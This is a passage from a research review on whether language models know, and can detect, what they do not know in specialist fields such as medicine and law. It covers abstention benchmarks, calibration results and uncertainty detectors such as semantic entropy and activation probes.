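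Studies of professional questions also suggest that models know less about subjects with little training text, but this evidence is less direct. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Google researchers (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), cites the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's relevant features. The survey also cites work by Dahl and colleagues on American law, and reports that models that do well on bar examinations often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedure and rarely cited cases. As the survey describes them, these studies compare kinds of question, not amounts of training text, so scarce text may be only part of the cause.

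### Knowing less and noticing less

People often combine the claims that models know less about fields with little training text and that they are worse at noticing what they don't know in those fields. The studies above test only the first claim. A model notices what it doesn't know if its confidence is lower when its answer is wrong, which researchers can measure separately from accuracy.

The two claims are easy to confuse because a model that answers fewer questions correctly will make more mistakes with high confidence, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a model's confidence passes a threshold on 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, both in a field with plenty of training text and in one with little.

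| | Common field | Scarce field |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before applying the threshold | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right answers that pass | 76 | 19 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 4 | 16 |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 95% | 54% |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both fields. Yet in the field with less training text, nearly half the answers that pass the confidence threshold are wrong. A stricter threshold might fix this. If confidence were a worse signal in that field, with right and wrong answers scoring about the same, no threshold would fix the problem.

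Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the second claim in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models simple questions about films, songs and basketball players, and used the average probability of the tokens in each answer as the model's confidence in it. They checked how often a confidence threshold correctly separated right answers from wrong ones. When a model got under 25% or over 75% of the questions right, they balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers to avoid distorting this figure.

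| Question | Answers sorted correctly by confidence | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 81.9% | 0.780 |
| Who performed this song? | 80.7% | 0.775 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 68.7% | 0.741 |

Accuracy was lowest on the basketball questions, and confidence was also a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. This supports the claim that models' confidence is less reliable in fields they know less about. Confidence was a poorer guide because it differed less between right and wrong answers, although the wrong answers had slightly lower average confidence than those on other questions.

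The comparison is also uneven. The basketball figures cover only three models, because the others got too few answers right to include. When ChatGPT was wrong about a birthplace, it kept naming the same well-known cities. The number of distinct wrong answers was only 13% of the number of mistakes, against 79% for films. Some of its right answers may also have been lucky guesses at well-known cities, and confidence can't easily distinguish those from wrong guesses.

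Comparisons within each set of questions avoid some of these problems. Ni and colleagues controlled for the popularity of the answer and how often it appears alongside the subject, and found that models tended to be slightly less confident in wrong answers about less popular subjects. The correlation was about 0.05 for films and 0.16 for basketball players, and close to zero for songs in several models. Badhe and colleagues cite another study that similarly found that errors rise steadily as popularity falls, while confidence does not fall in proportion.

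The familiarity of the wrong answer seems to matter more. Around 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known director. On questions about films and songs, all the models were also more confident in a wrong answer when it often appears alongside the subject, as a film's producer might. A model asked about a rare disease could make the same mistake and confidently name a common disease with similar symptoms. However, this study tested only simple factual questions and shows correlations, not causes.

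*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4's ability to identify incorrect statements was 21% lower on unusual statements than on common ones. This is a test of knowledge, and a model can fail it while being suitably unsure of its answers, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 recognised what it did not know. The paper also classed statements as unusual when a language model gave them a low probability, not by counting the training text about them.

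There is strong evidence that models know less about fields with little training text. The evidence that they are also worse at detecting what they don't know in those fields is thin and mixed, and comes mostly from small or older models.

### What the counts miss in a specialist field

Page views measure how often people read about a topic, not how much has been written about it. A rare disease may get many views after a celebrity announces a diagnosis, even if no new clinical literature appears. A technical standard may get almost none although engineers use it every day. Badhe and colleagues similarly note that document counts don't reflect how important a fact is to a field. A fact that is rare on the web may be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law.

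Document counts can overstate how much useful text a field has. Thousands of public pages may mention a safety standard and the equipment it covers, while the required values appear only in a document that the publisher sells. Kandpal and colleagues' method would count each of those pages as relevant to a question if the page happened to name the answer, even if none of them stated the requirement. It would also count 500 copies of one press release as 500 documents, although Yandex's experiments suggest that a model learns more from varied wording than from repetition.

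Document counts can also be too low. Paracetamol is also called acetaminophen and has many trade names, and linking software will miss documents that use a name it doesn't recognise. Even a correct count may overstate what the model can use, because the model may have learned a fact under one name and fail to recall it under another.

Document counts can't measure how much a model knows about practices that were never published. Badhe and colleagues include diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices among the knowledge that text rarely records. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no matching document, because a count of zero usually meant that the software had failed to link a name. That was reasonable for trivia, but in a specialist field it could remove the questions that matter most. The method also relies on pairs of names, so it doesn't fit many professional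 rules, such as a filing deadline with three exceptions.

Counts help least where nearly all of them are low. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and three popularity measures. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong from 81.9% to 91.4% for films, but only from 68.7% to 71.8% for basketball players, whose names rarely appear alongside their birthplaces.

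The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training documents, so outsiders can't count them but can test the models directly. Calderon and colleagues built their questions automatically from Wikipedia pages and suggest that the same process may work on other collections. Running their full test on a leading model costs about $500. The process needs documents, so an expert has to write the questions about practices that nobody has written down.

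## Examinations in medicine, law and other specialist fields

An ordinary examination gives no credit for abstaining, so it can't show whether a model abstains when it should. Newer tests invite the model to decline, add an "I don't know" option, or include questions that have no right answer. The models in the tests below could not search for documents. Most abstained far too rarely, though one older model improved greatly when told in the prompt that some questions might be unanswerable.

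### Professional facts in 42 subjects

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released the broadest of these tests, *AA-Omniscience*, in November 2025. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

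The prompt asks for the answer alone. It adds that a model that does not know, or needs more context or tools, should make this clear, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test reports two main scores besides accuracy:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

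hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the earlier example with 100 questions, System A (40 right, 60 wrong) has an index of −20, and System B (35 right, 15 wrong, 50 declined) has +20. Their hallucination rates are 100% (60 of 60) and 23% (15 of 65).

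System B's hallucination rate of 23% is its share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined. Of the answers it gave, 30% were wrong (15 of 50). The hallucination rate falls even when a model declines questions it could have answered, and a model that declines everything has a rate of zero.

The table gives some of the scores at launch. Values marked "about" follow from the other two columns.

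| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by always abstaining. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many right as GPT-5 but had a better index because it declined much more often.

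Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are too old to guide the choice of a tool today, but two of the findings may last longer. Among models with published weights, larger ones got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model also depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

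GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the developers used results from several companies' models to keep the set difficult, so a score of 36% does not mean that a model knows 36% of what a professional needs. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The developers also acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour related models.

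The scores are much less precise for a single topic, which has about 143 questions on average. For a model that gets 35% right and 50% wrong, an index based on 143 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The developers published only a tenth of the questions, or about 14 per topic, which widens the margin to about 48 points. They warn against using this public set to compare models within a field. Scores barely changed when they repeated the full test ten times, but every run used the same questions, so the repetition doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions from that topic.

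### Medical questions that have no right answer

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, and generated textbooks and examination questions about it to separate memorised medical knowledge from skill at taking tests. MetaMedQA, another test by Griot and colleagues from the same year, puts 100 questions about an invented organ among 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Each question has four options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The "I don't know" option is correct for 162 questions, which concern the invented organ or have some defect, such as a reference to a missing image. "None of the above" is correct for another 115.

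In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho reran MetaMedQA on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and on Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe had released that month (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026). A decision model takes a description of a case and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains Jev to make these probabilities match how often the options are right.

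Jev can only pick answers from its list, so it can't invent a drug that does not exist. Some people have therefore described it as unable to hallucinate, but it can still pick a false option and give it a high probability. It must also pick something, so it can abstain explicitly only if the list includes an option for that.

| Correct answer | Questions | Jev chose it | GPT-6 Sol chose it (with reasoning) |
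|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary option | 1,096 | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 10.5% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol was better at medicine and at rejecting the listed options when all of them were wrong, but no better at choosing "I don't know". Without reasoning, it chose "I don't know" for only 4.3% of the questions where that was the right answer. Jev chose it 18 times in the whole test and was right 17 times, so its problem was that it abstained too rarely.

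Neither model had any warning that a question might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of these questions with Griot and colleagues' basic prompt, and on 44.4–51.8% with prompts that warned it. Much of the failure may therefore come from models treating every examination question as answerable. Even with the warning, GPT-4o missed about half of the unanswerable questions. A warning could also make a model decline questions it can answer, so the increase alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The newer models in this rerun did not receive the warning.

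The 10.5% also slightly understates Jev's performance. Of the 100 questions about the invented organ, Jev answered 10 with "I don't know", 38 with "None of the above" and 52 with an ordinary option. "None of the above" counts as wrong on the test, though it is a sensible reply when the organ does not exist. If we accept both replies, Jev avoided a false option on 58 of the 162 unanswerable questions (36%) and endorsed one on the other 104.

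Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence that GPT-6 Sol stated, with a calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers, while Jev did so for 48 of its 346. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, both got about 94% right, so Jev's better calibration did not make it the safer choice for a system with a confidence threshold. GPT-6 Sol made fewer mistakes overall, and its confidence still ranked its answers well enough to match Jev's accuracy on that half.

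Jev's confidence was much less useful for predicting whether its answers were correct on DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 difficult diagnostic cases. Its AUROC was 0.645, and about a quarter of the answers to which it assigned at least 90% probability were wrong. Both models also tended not to call evidence inconclusive, choosing "maybe" only about a quarter of the time on 55 research questions for which it was the right reading of the abstract provided. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each model once and describe their findings as preliminary.

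### Removing the answer or a fact about the patient

Researchers can also turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, did this in a test called MedAbstain. They took about 2,000 questions from a set of American licensing questions and from AMBOSS, a private collection, and prepared each in four versions:

| | No abstain option | Abstain option added |
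|---|---|---|
| Full question | Original | Model may abstain, but can answer |
| Key fact removed | Model has to guess | Model should usually abstain |

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the fact most needed to answer the question correctly and rewrote the question without it. Machcha and colleagues then measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty.

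Adding the abstain option increased the models' uncertainty more than removing the key fact did. Ideally the missing fact would increase it more, because that is what makes the question unsafe to answer. Part of the increase from the abstain option may occur simply because the model spreads its probability over one more option. Larger models did not consistently abstain better, and neither solved examples nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference.

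In a check of 50 questions, annotators judged whether a clinician would abstain from answering after the key fact was removed. They said yes for 38 of the 49 questions with a usable judgement. The tested models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained on 5 of these 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11. With so few questions, the true rate for cases that call for abstention could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

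The check also shows that questions automatically made to be unanswerable may be answerable. In 11 of the 49 cases, the annotators thought that a clinician could still answer with confidence, so a scorer that always expected abstention would have marked a good answer as a failure. The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. The models were told that one option was correct and asked to make their "best effort" to select it, whereas models taking AA-Omniscience are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

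Prompts that press models to answer are unlikely to explain all such failures. In MedQAbstain, a separate test from *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is missing and the options include "I abstain", presented as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose to abstain, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

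Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *ReMedQA* that some models got over 50% of medical questions right with the question hidden, by exploiting cues in the structure of the test. A model that can't see the question has no basis for thinking it knows the answer, so a habit of always choosing something from the list, which ordinary tests can reward, seems a more likely explanation than overconfidence about medicine.

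A missing fact about a patient also calls for a different response from missing medical knowledge, because a doctor can ask the patient for it. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models from 2026 choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact, and passing the case to a clinician. They showed the models each of 50 synthetic cases at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts, without telling them how much was still hidden.

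In 137 of these 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. Even when all the facts were shown, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92%. A single "abstain" option would not have distinguished a model that requests more information from one that hands over the case.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's requests for facts were useful. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after receiving a random one. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the chosen facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

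### Choosing a legal precedent that is not on the list

When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a note in parentheses stating its holding, or what the court decided. Each question in CaseHOLD, a dataset built from published court opinions, omits one of these holdings, and the model must pick it from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

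Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings is correct". In a random 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The study compared four decision models, which are built on large language models, with six generative models, the usual kind that write text.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when a right one was listed | Accuracy on all 5,314 |
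|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
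| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Jev was the least likely to cite a case when no listed holding was right, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Its advantage over the best generative model almost disappears if we count all the wrong citations, including those where a model overlooked the right holding. These approximate counts follow from the published percentages:

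| | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holding, right one missing | 503 | 631 |
| Wrong holding, right one listed | 460 | 364 |
| All wrong citations | 963 | 995 |
| Needless abstentions | 955 | 153 |

Jev made about 32 fewer wrong citations than Gemini, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 800 more needless abstentions. The comparison also depends on how often the right holding is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of the questions. If it were missing from fewer than about 25%, Jev would make more wrong citations than Gemini at these error rates. A test of abstention should therefore use a realistic share of unanswerable questions, or at least report the two kinds of error separately, as Demir does.

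A user can adjust how cautious a decision model is by setting a threshold on its probabilities. By default, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions that had no correct holding and needlessly abstained on 1.8% of the others. With the threshold set to match Gemini's 4.2% rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider recognised 57.7%. Gemini still did better, at 62.2%, but pplx-decider cost about one fifty-fifth as much per question.

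When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of the questions. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct outcomes barely changed, at about 78%, but this includes questions that went to a person because the models disagreed and no listed holding was right.

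Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. When Demir treated it as five times as bad, a combination of two models was best for every pair tested. When Demir treated it as ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sent over half the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no study that measures the real ratio in legal work.

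The six generative models ran with little or no reasoning and a single prompt, so they might do better under other settings. The questions also test something other than missing knowledge. When Demir gave the models only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest model picked the correct holding about three times in four, against one in five by chance. In many of the 1,670 altered questions, a strong model had therefore probably learned what the cited case decided and still chose another holding. It would have no such memory of an obscure local case to check the options against.

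Demir also tested whether a small model could learn from Jev when to abstain. Many law firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so they would need a model that runs on their own computers. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 CaseHOLD training questions, either to match Jev's probabilities or to give the correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when a right one was listed | Calibration error |
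|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |

Before training, the model answered "none" to most questions, whether or not the right holding was among the options. After 90 minutes of training on one graphics processor, it behaved almost exactly like Jev and was better calibrated (0.025 against 0.056, where lower is better). Training on correct answers produced a more accurate model, but that model picked a holding more often when none was right.

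This could help in fields where expert labels are expensive, because the student model was never given the correct answers. But it was trained on 10,000 questions, and Demir could remove the correct holding from some of them only because the court opinions show which one it is. The student also copies its teacher's mistakes. If Jev is badly calibrated in a field, copying its probabilities will not correct that, and checking its calibration still requires labelled questions.

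### Reasoning before answering

Writing out intermediate reasoning could help a model notice that something is missing, or help it build a convincing case for a wrong answer. According to Demir's summary, *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues spanning twenty datasets, found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining.

Later results are mixed on whether reasoning makes models more likely to abstain. Machcha and colleagues tested several Qwen models with "thinking mode" on and off. With it on, the models were slightly more accurate but abstained slightly less on both sets of medical questions. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's rerun of MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol abstained more with reasoning. Of the 162 questions that called for "I don't know", it chose that answer on 14 with reasoning and 7 without.

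Both differences are small, and both studies compare a model with reasoning switched on and off. *AbstentionBench* makes a claim about training, which changes the model's weights. Training could make a model less likely to abstain in general, even if reasoning on a particular question helps a little. The GPT-6 Sol result therefore does not overturn the earlier finding, and the Qwen result supports it only indirectly. In both studies, switching reasoning on had a much smaller effect than warning GPT-4o that some questions had no answer.

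### Missing answers and missing knowledge

Most of these tests create questions that nobody should answer as written. In a specialist field, the more common problem is that the model never learned the answer to a valid question.

| Test | What is missing | Could a fully informed expert answer? |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Nothing | Yes |
| MetaMedQA, invented organ | A real subject | No |
| MedAbstain, key fact removed | A fact about the patient | Sometimes |
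| CaseHOLD, holding removed | The right option | Yes, by rejecting the whole list |

Only AA-Omniscience directly tests whether a model declines to answer questions about real facts it may not know. Success on questions about an invented organ might not carry over to real facts, because the unfamiliar name is a clue that the model doesn't know the answer. With a rare disease, the model may have seen the name in hundreds of documents, even if none of them gave the dose of the drug that treats it. Failure might not carry over either, because a model that always picks an option from a list might be more willing to say "I don't know" when it has to write its own answer.

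The medical and legal tests also draw on well-documented material, namely licensing examinations and American case law. AA-Omniscience covers narrower topics, but it draws its questions from authoritative publications. None of these tests measures how often a model would abstain on questions about a small town's bylaws or a technical standard rarely discussed in public. A low score on law in general is a reason to test a local legal tool, but it can't replace that test.

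Such a test needs real questions from the field's documents and two rounds of answers. In the first round, the tester samples many answers to each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to find out which facts the model can produce at all. In the second, the tester asks each question once, with a prompt that allows the model to decline. The tester should report separately how often the model declined the questions it could not answer and how often it declined the ones it could. Writing the questions automatically from source documents, as AA-Omniscience does, could reduce the work, though people would still need to check them.

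## Detecting missing knowledge from a model's answers and activations

Models rarely abstain on their own, but a developer can add a detector without changing the model. The detector scores each question or answer by how likely the model is to be right, and the system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Some detectors need only the text of the model's answers. Others need the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes as it processes a text) or the probabilities it gave to its words. Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold its activations, so outsiders can use activation-based detectors only on models with public weights.

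### Asking the model to judge itself

The simplest way to detect missing knowledge is to ask the model for its confidence along with its answer. This method can be used with any model, but the stated confidence is often too high, as it was for most of GPT-6 Sol's wrong answers on MetaMedQA.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took the judgement from the model's probabilities instead. In their method, P(True), the model first answers the question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". In the ciprofloxacin example, the second prompt would include the proposed answer "people with asthma", and a low score would be a reason to abstain.

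P(True) worked poorly without solved examples in the prompt, because most scores were close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and multi-step mathematics than for short answers. The method's weakness is that the model judging the answer has the same gaps as the model that wrote it. Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

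Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it had written anything. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were right from the question alone. If 20 were right, the target was about 67%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Adding a relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised P(IK) from 18% to 78% on one obscure question.

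Unlike the other detectors described here, P(IK) required fine-tuning the whole model. It can also be high for reasons other than knowledge. If a question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time. P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so the score depends partly on the particular model.

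### Comparing several answers to one question

A model that lacks a fact will often give a different answer each time it is asked. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Given the same prompt asking for the drug's target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D.

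Counting different wordings would overstate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures disagreement between meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability *p* of each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

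A simpler "discrete" version uses each group's share of the ten answers as *p*, so it needs only the text of the answers. It worked about as well in the researchers' tests. The table shows some results in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and 1 | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
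| Ten different meanings | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| Ten identical right answers | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Ten identical wrong answers | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |

The last two rows show errors that the method cannot detect. If a model has learned a false statement, or always makes the same wrong inference, its answers agree and semantic entropy is zero, so no threshold can separate the error from a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and does not guarantee factual accuracy.

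Many errors seem to be arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one in the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. Semantic entropy also worked on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. The researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. This method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

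The method takes a lot of computation for a tool that answers many questions. The system has to write ten answers and then group them, which takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons in each direction if no two answers agree. It can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. Such errors could be worse in specialist fields. For example, a comparison model that fails to match paracetamol with acetaminophen, two names for the same drug, would separate answers that agree.

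*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows because it requires no retraining. It could be a useful extra check, but a hospital that skips human review when entropy is low would miss every error the model makes consistently, such as always naming the same wrong contraindication.

### Scores available before the model answers

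A system can avoid sampling answers if it can tell from the question alone that the model will fail. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and read the probability of "Yes" without having it generate any text. Their full method, Internal Confidence, calculates this probability from the activations at every layer and at several of the last tokens of the prompt, then averages the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and last token. It needs no training but requires access to the activations.

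| AUROC of Internal Confidence | Trivia | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

These scores are better than guessing but too low for the method to decide alone whether a medical tool should answer. All three models did worse on science than on trivia. The method's main advantage is speed, as this comparison on mathematics problems with the Qwen model shows:

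| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 | 25.1 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 22.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 151.8 |

The paper's text describes Internal Confidence as the best of these, but answer probability has a higher AUROC in its table. Semantic entropy ranked last here, although it had beaten P(True) in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The two comparisons used different models and questions, and the mathematics grader also checked the reasoning steps. A developer should therefore compare methods on the kind of question the model is meant to answer before choosing one.

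A method that ranks answers well can still be poorly calibrated. On trivia, Internal Confidence had the highest AUROC of any method tried with Qwen, but its calibration error was 0.27. A plain average over the same layers and tokens ranked answers slightly worse but had a calibration error of only 0.04. Internal Confidence could therefore help a system decide which questions to send to a slower method, but its scores should not appear to users as percentages.

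A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. The model's weights stay the same, and scoring an answer takes almost no compute, but training the probe requires labelled questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on 400 questions per dataset to compare with semantic entropy. Its average AUROC was 0.687, about the same as P(True).

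A more specific signal is whether the model recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this in two Gemma 2 models from Google and in Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A feature often corresponds to something a person can understand, such as a topic or a tone.

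The researchers asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. The highest-scoring features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

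To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown name" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about names it did not know. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known name" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. This shows that the features help control whether that model declines to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

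A detector could read these features without changing them, but it would detect only whether the model recognises a name. The name "ciprofloxacin" appears often in medical text, so a model may well recognise it without knowing that people with myasthenia gravis must avoid the drug. The discarded names are also the hard cases in practice, because the model knew one fact about each and might not have known another.

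### Detectors for models that outsiders can't open

If a commercial model returns only its answers and their probabilities, a developer can train a separate model to predict when those answers are wrong. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called LSCL in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*. They tested it on Chinese medical licensing questions and Chinese financial questions.

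LSCL trains a small network to predict a target based on the probability *p* that the model assigns to its answer. The target is *p* if the answer is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 has a target of 0.05. Answers with a probability near 0.5 have targets near 0.5 whether they are right or wrong. In use, the network has no reference answer, so it estimates the target from the question, the answer and *p*. Two cut-offs then divide the estimates into "Know", "Sciolism" (partial knowledge) and "Unknow".

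Low targets mark confident mistakes, which sampling tends to miss, so LSCL would fill an important gap if it could find them. It did better overall than the alternatives Sheng and colleagues tried. On a score that averages performance over the three groups, where 1 is perfect, LSCL reached 0.64–0.70. The best alternative in each test reached 0.46–0.65, and asking the model for its confidence reached 0.06–0.40.

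LSCL was much worse at finding the confident mistakes. In four of the six tests, the models had correctly answered 59–68% of the questions that it labelled "Unknow", so a system that abstained on them would have discarded more right answers than wrong ones. (The paper gives 41% for the other two tests, but the figures for two different models match to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.) For one model, 195 medical questions belonged in the "Unknow" group. LSCL put only 25 questions there, and the model had answered about 15 of those correctly, so LSCL missed nearly all of the 195.

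The method also needs far more labels than a field with little data is likely to have. The next table compares what each detector requires. The numbers of labelled questions come from the studies above.

| Detector | Access to the model | Extra work per question | Labelled questions to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few extra words | None |
| P(True) | Word probabilities | One more prompt, or several samples as well | Up to 20 |
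| Semantic entropy, discrete version | Text | Ten answers and their comparison | None |
| Internal Confidence | Activations | One reading of the question | None, or two examples for the smallest model |
| Probe | Activations | Almost none | 400 |
| LSCL | Text and word probabilities | One run of a small network | 26,000–30,000 |

One variant of LSCL uses the model's stated confidence instead of word probabilities, but it needs just as many labels. Every detector in the table also needs some labelled questions to choose a threshold and check that the detector works.

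### Errors that look like knowledge inside the model

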